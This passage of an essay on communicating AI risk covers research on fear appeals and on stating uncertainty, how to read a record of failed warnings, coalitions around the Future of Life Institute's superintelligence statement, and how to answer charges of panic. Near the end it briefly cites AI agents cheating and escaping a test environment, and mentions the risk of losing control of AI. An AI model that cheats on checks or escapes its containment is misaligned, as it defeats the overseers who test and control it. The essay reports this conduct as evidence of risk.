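The message ends with a request because research on fear appeals found that frightening messages work better when people can do something about the threat. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, contains many other possible requests, including off-switches for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and pre-release tests of whether a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts. A speaker should probably pick one. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* tentatively suggests that describing several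 contrasting futures in one message may make the good one seem less achievable.

### Can calm language hide a grave danger?

Some people who take the danger seriously think careful wording makes it harder to communicate. The climate scientist James Hansen argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that scientists' habitual caution was keeping the public from hearing how far the sea might rise. "We may rue reticence," he wrote, "if it serves to lock in future disasters." Mowshowitz similarly criticizes Amodei for discussing the possibility of machines taking over the world under the heading "autonomy risks". "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," Mowshowitz writes. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, by Nate Soares, adds that listeners are more likely to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker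 seems ashamed of it.

These are good objections to euphemism, but not to precision. A speaker can replace "autonomy risks" with the blunter "kill most of us" and still say "2%" in the same sentence. Hansen's own remedy was for a panel of leading scientists to promptly write a report in plain language. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* used the word "extinction" in a single sober sentence. It gave no probability or date, but its purpose was to show how many experts were worried.

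Amodei blames the political backlash against AI safety on people who used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" in 2023 and 2024. Mowshowitz blames companies and investors with money at stake, and the passing of time without a disaster. Neither has tested his explanation, and both could be partly right.

A little evidence suggests that an audience can take in a grave claim from a discussion that presents both sides. At a public event at Harvard, people heard a talk on existential risk from AI and then a two-sided conversation about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The estimates of those who had known least about the subject changed most. But people who choose to attend such a talk, and whose median estimate is already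 50%, are hardly typical, and the survey cannot show that 70% is the better estimate.

### What admitting doubt does to trust

Scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, some participants read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read, instead of the range, that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

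Across the four online experiments, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number (*d* = −0.15) and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it (*d* = −0.03). The vague sentence lowered trust in both more (*d* = −0.55 and −0.21, respectively). In the fifth experiment, readers of the BBC News website trusted an unemployment rate about as much with a range as without one.

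Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested Covid figures on 10,519 people in 12 countries and found much the same. They then tested forecasts of Covid deaths, which are closer to the case of AI, on 2,309 people in Britain, and again giving a range did little harm to trust. However, they also cite an experiment in which a range around predicted deaths did reduce trust in scientists. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source.

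Stating uncertainty can raise some people's trust and lower others', even when the average effect is zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Prior beliefs may explain some of this difference. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to trust a hedged claim less if they already agreed with it, and more if they did not. If that is right, caveats about AI risk will lower trust among the speaker's supporters and raise it among sceptics, who are the people the speaker needs to persuade.

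The type of uncertainty matters a little too. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly improved credibility (*d* = 0.09), whereas reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (*d* = −0.12). Experts on AI do disagree, and a speaker who hides this to avoid a small loss of credibility will lose far more when an opponent points it out. It also seems better for scientists to state the limits of their work themselves. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students who read news articles about cancer research found the scientists more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists themselves had pointed out the study's weaknesses.

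None of this research tested a sentence like "there is a 10% chance of catastrophe". As AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* points out, van der Bles and colleagues did not study the probabilities that people attach to their beliefs. Statisticians calculate the range around an unemployment figure from survey data, but the range around an AI forecast is mostly judgement, and audiences may be less forgiving of it.

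Admitting doubt helps most clearly when a claim later turns out to be wrong. In Dries, McDowell and colleagues' *When evidence changes*, 800 people read a statement by an invented health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and then learned that it did. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) found a similar result with 328 British adults in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. When conflicting information appeared about a vaccine's effectiveness, people who had heard a confident announcement lost more trust in the government than those who had heard a cautious one, and also became less willing to be vaccinated (*d* = 0.34).

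### Ten sound warnings

People who warn about unlikely disasters should expect to look wrong most of the time. Suppose researchers warn about ten unrelated disasters and correctly put the chance of each at 10%. Each disaster has a 90% chance of not happening, so the chance that none of them happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even though the researchers made no mistakes.

The quiet decade should still count somewhat against the warnings. If the true chance of each disaster had been 1%, all ten would have passed quietly about 90% of the time. That outcome is about 2.6 times as likely if the risks were 1% as if they were 10%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now be about 72% confident in the lower one. This is a real loss of credibility, but far from proof that the 10% figure was wrong. If each risk were 10%, it would take 29 warnings in a row without a disaster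 for the chance of such a run to fall below 5%.

Warnings about AI are usually related, which makes their track record even harder to interpret. Suppose ten warnings each have a 10% chance of coming true, and all depend on one assumption, such as that companies will let agents run power stations. If that assumption is wrong, all ten may fail to come true. In the extreme case, where either all ten come true or none do, the chance that none do is 90%, the same as for a single warning.

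If someone gave each of ten disasters a low probability and none happened, the estimates may still have been sound, but someone who said each disaster "will" happen was wrong ten times. It also helps to publish all the warnings in one place and report on each when its date arrives, so that neither critics nor supporters can cite only the cases that suit them.

### Should researchers campaign with Steve Bannon?

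In October 2025, Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists as signatories the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti.

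An alliance like this reaches people who would never read a statement by computer scientists. Fox News covered the statement, and Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported it to its followers. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute. Religious signatories also bring moral authority. Moore called building superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous, a judgement that carries more weight from a minister than from an engineer. Because Rice and Bannon both signed, opponents will find it hard to present the cause as one party's.

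The wider attention has a drawback. Fortune's headline for *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) described the signatories as wanting a ban "before it destroys the world", words that are not in the statement. Allies also continue to make their own claims. Before the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute held in Washington in September 2026, Bannon said that "the Oligarchs" had "lied from the beginning" about the dangers. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) quoted him and also announced Jacob Coxon as a speaker. Coxon had made a different charge, that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Bannon's claim is also hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's public warning about superhuman AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

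Joint statements also tend to accumulate demands. The 2025 statement makes one. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from the following March, also calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for some executives, and warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Its endorsers include Bengio and Joe Allen, who sees transhumanism as a rival religion. A researcher who signed it out of concern about losing control of AI may have to defend all 33 of its principles.

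The narrow statement seems worth signing, and the long one is riskier. People can support the same demand for different reasons, as long as each of them states their own publicly. Project Liberty Institute did something like this when it endorsed the declaration with a printed note that the liability provisions needed more work. But even a short text can mean different things to different signatories. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the 2025 statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", though the text uses the word "prohibition".

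It is still unclear whether such alliances change policy. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, but that was also a week after Coxon's resignation, and she may have had other reasons.

### Correcting an ally

Campaigners should themselves correct exaggerations like the one in the publicity for the statement. Hardin reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. In the same press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people with no opinion. Critics who notice this have an excuse to ignore the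 64%, which is a strong result.

The best evidence suggests that a correction will not damage campaigners, though they may fear it will. In *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg, who either doubted one of his old findings or insisted that the study had no weaknesses. In the first of two experiments, readers thought the self-critical Romberg was more honest and well-meaning, and no less expert. His plans for future research mattered more, and when he refused to adopt reforms, readers' ratings of his integrity fell by more than a point on a six-point scale.

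The experiments tested a scientist correcting his own work, whereas correcting a colleague may look like disloyalty. Still, the results suggest that a good correction includes the right figure, an explanation of the mistake, and what the campaign will do differently. It should appear wherever the original claim did.

### Speaking to believers

A researcher can address a church without taking a position on prophecy. In Hardin's press release, Kim warns against rushing to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control" and says people should use AI intentionally to relieve suffering. Believers can accept this message as a matter of responsibility, and secular engineers can accept all of it too. Camosy (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* that many people at the AI companies already share the Catholic Church's view of human beings, so researchers need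 not pretend to have common ground with the church.

A speaker who belongs to the faith is better still, as Koop's work with the Southern Baptists suggests. An outsider who doesn't believe in Revelation but quotes it anyway will probably sound false, and also lends a scientist's authority to a reading of the Bible that many Christians reject. If someone asks whether AI is the mark of the beast, the researcher can say that no laboratory test could settle that, and then describe the test results.

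Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor in South Carolina, told Higgins that secular talk of doom makes people think the preacher was right. A researcher speaking to Hutchinson's congregation should therefore explain how a forecast differs from a prophecy. Someone who says there is a 10% chance of disaster expects it not to happen and thinks people can make it less likely, while believers in a prophecy generally expect it to come true whatever policies the government adopts.

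### Answering the charge of panic

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls belief in superintelligence cult-like and describes the predicted machines as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". She points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that such machines are close, and researchers can agree that some of the talk is salesmanship without weakening their own case. They can answer the rest of the charge by defining the systems they mean. Amodei's "powerful AI" does not have to be conscious or know everything, and the agents in the rewritten warning only have to be connected to a water system and break a rule.

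The researcher can then offer evidence that a critic can check, such as the cheating rates and the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. Insulting the critic or citing how many famous people are worried would not show whether the alarm is out of proportion.

A calculation can partly show whether the researcher's request is proportionate to the risk. Suppose the power or water failure in the rewritten warning would cost $5 billion. A 10% chance of it over two years amounts to an expected loss of $250 million a year. If audits cost $50 million a year and halved the risk, they would prevent $125 million in expected losses each year, so the request is proportionate. The same calculation would not justify shutting down companies that take in more than $100 billion a year. The case for a shutdown would have to rest on the 2% chance of losing control, and the researcher should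 admit that they are least sure of that number.
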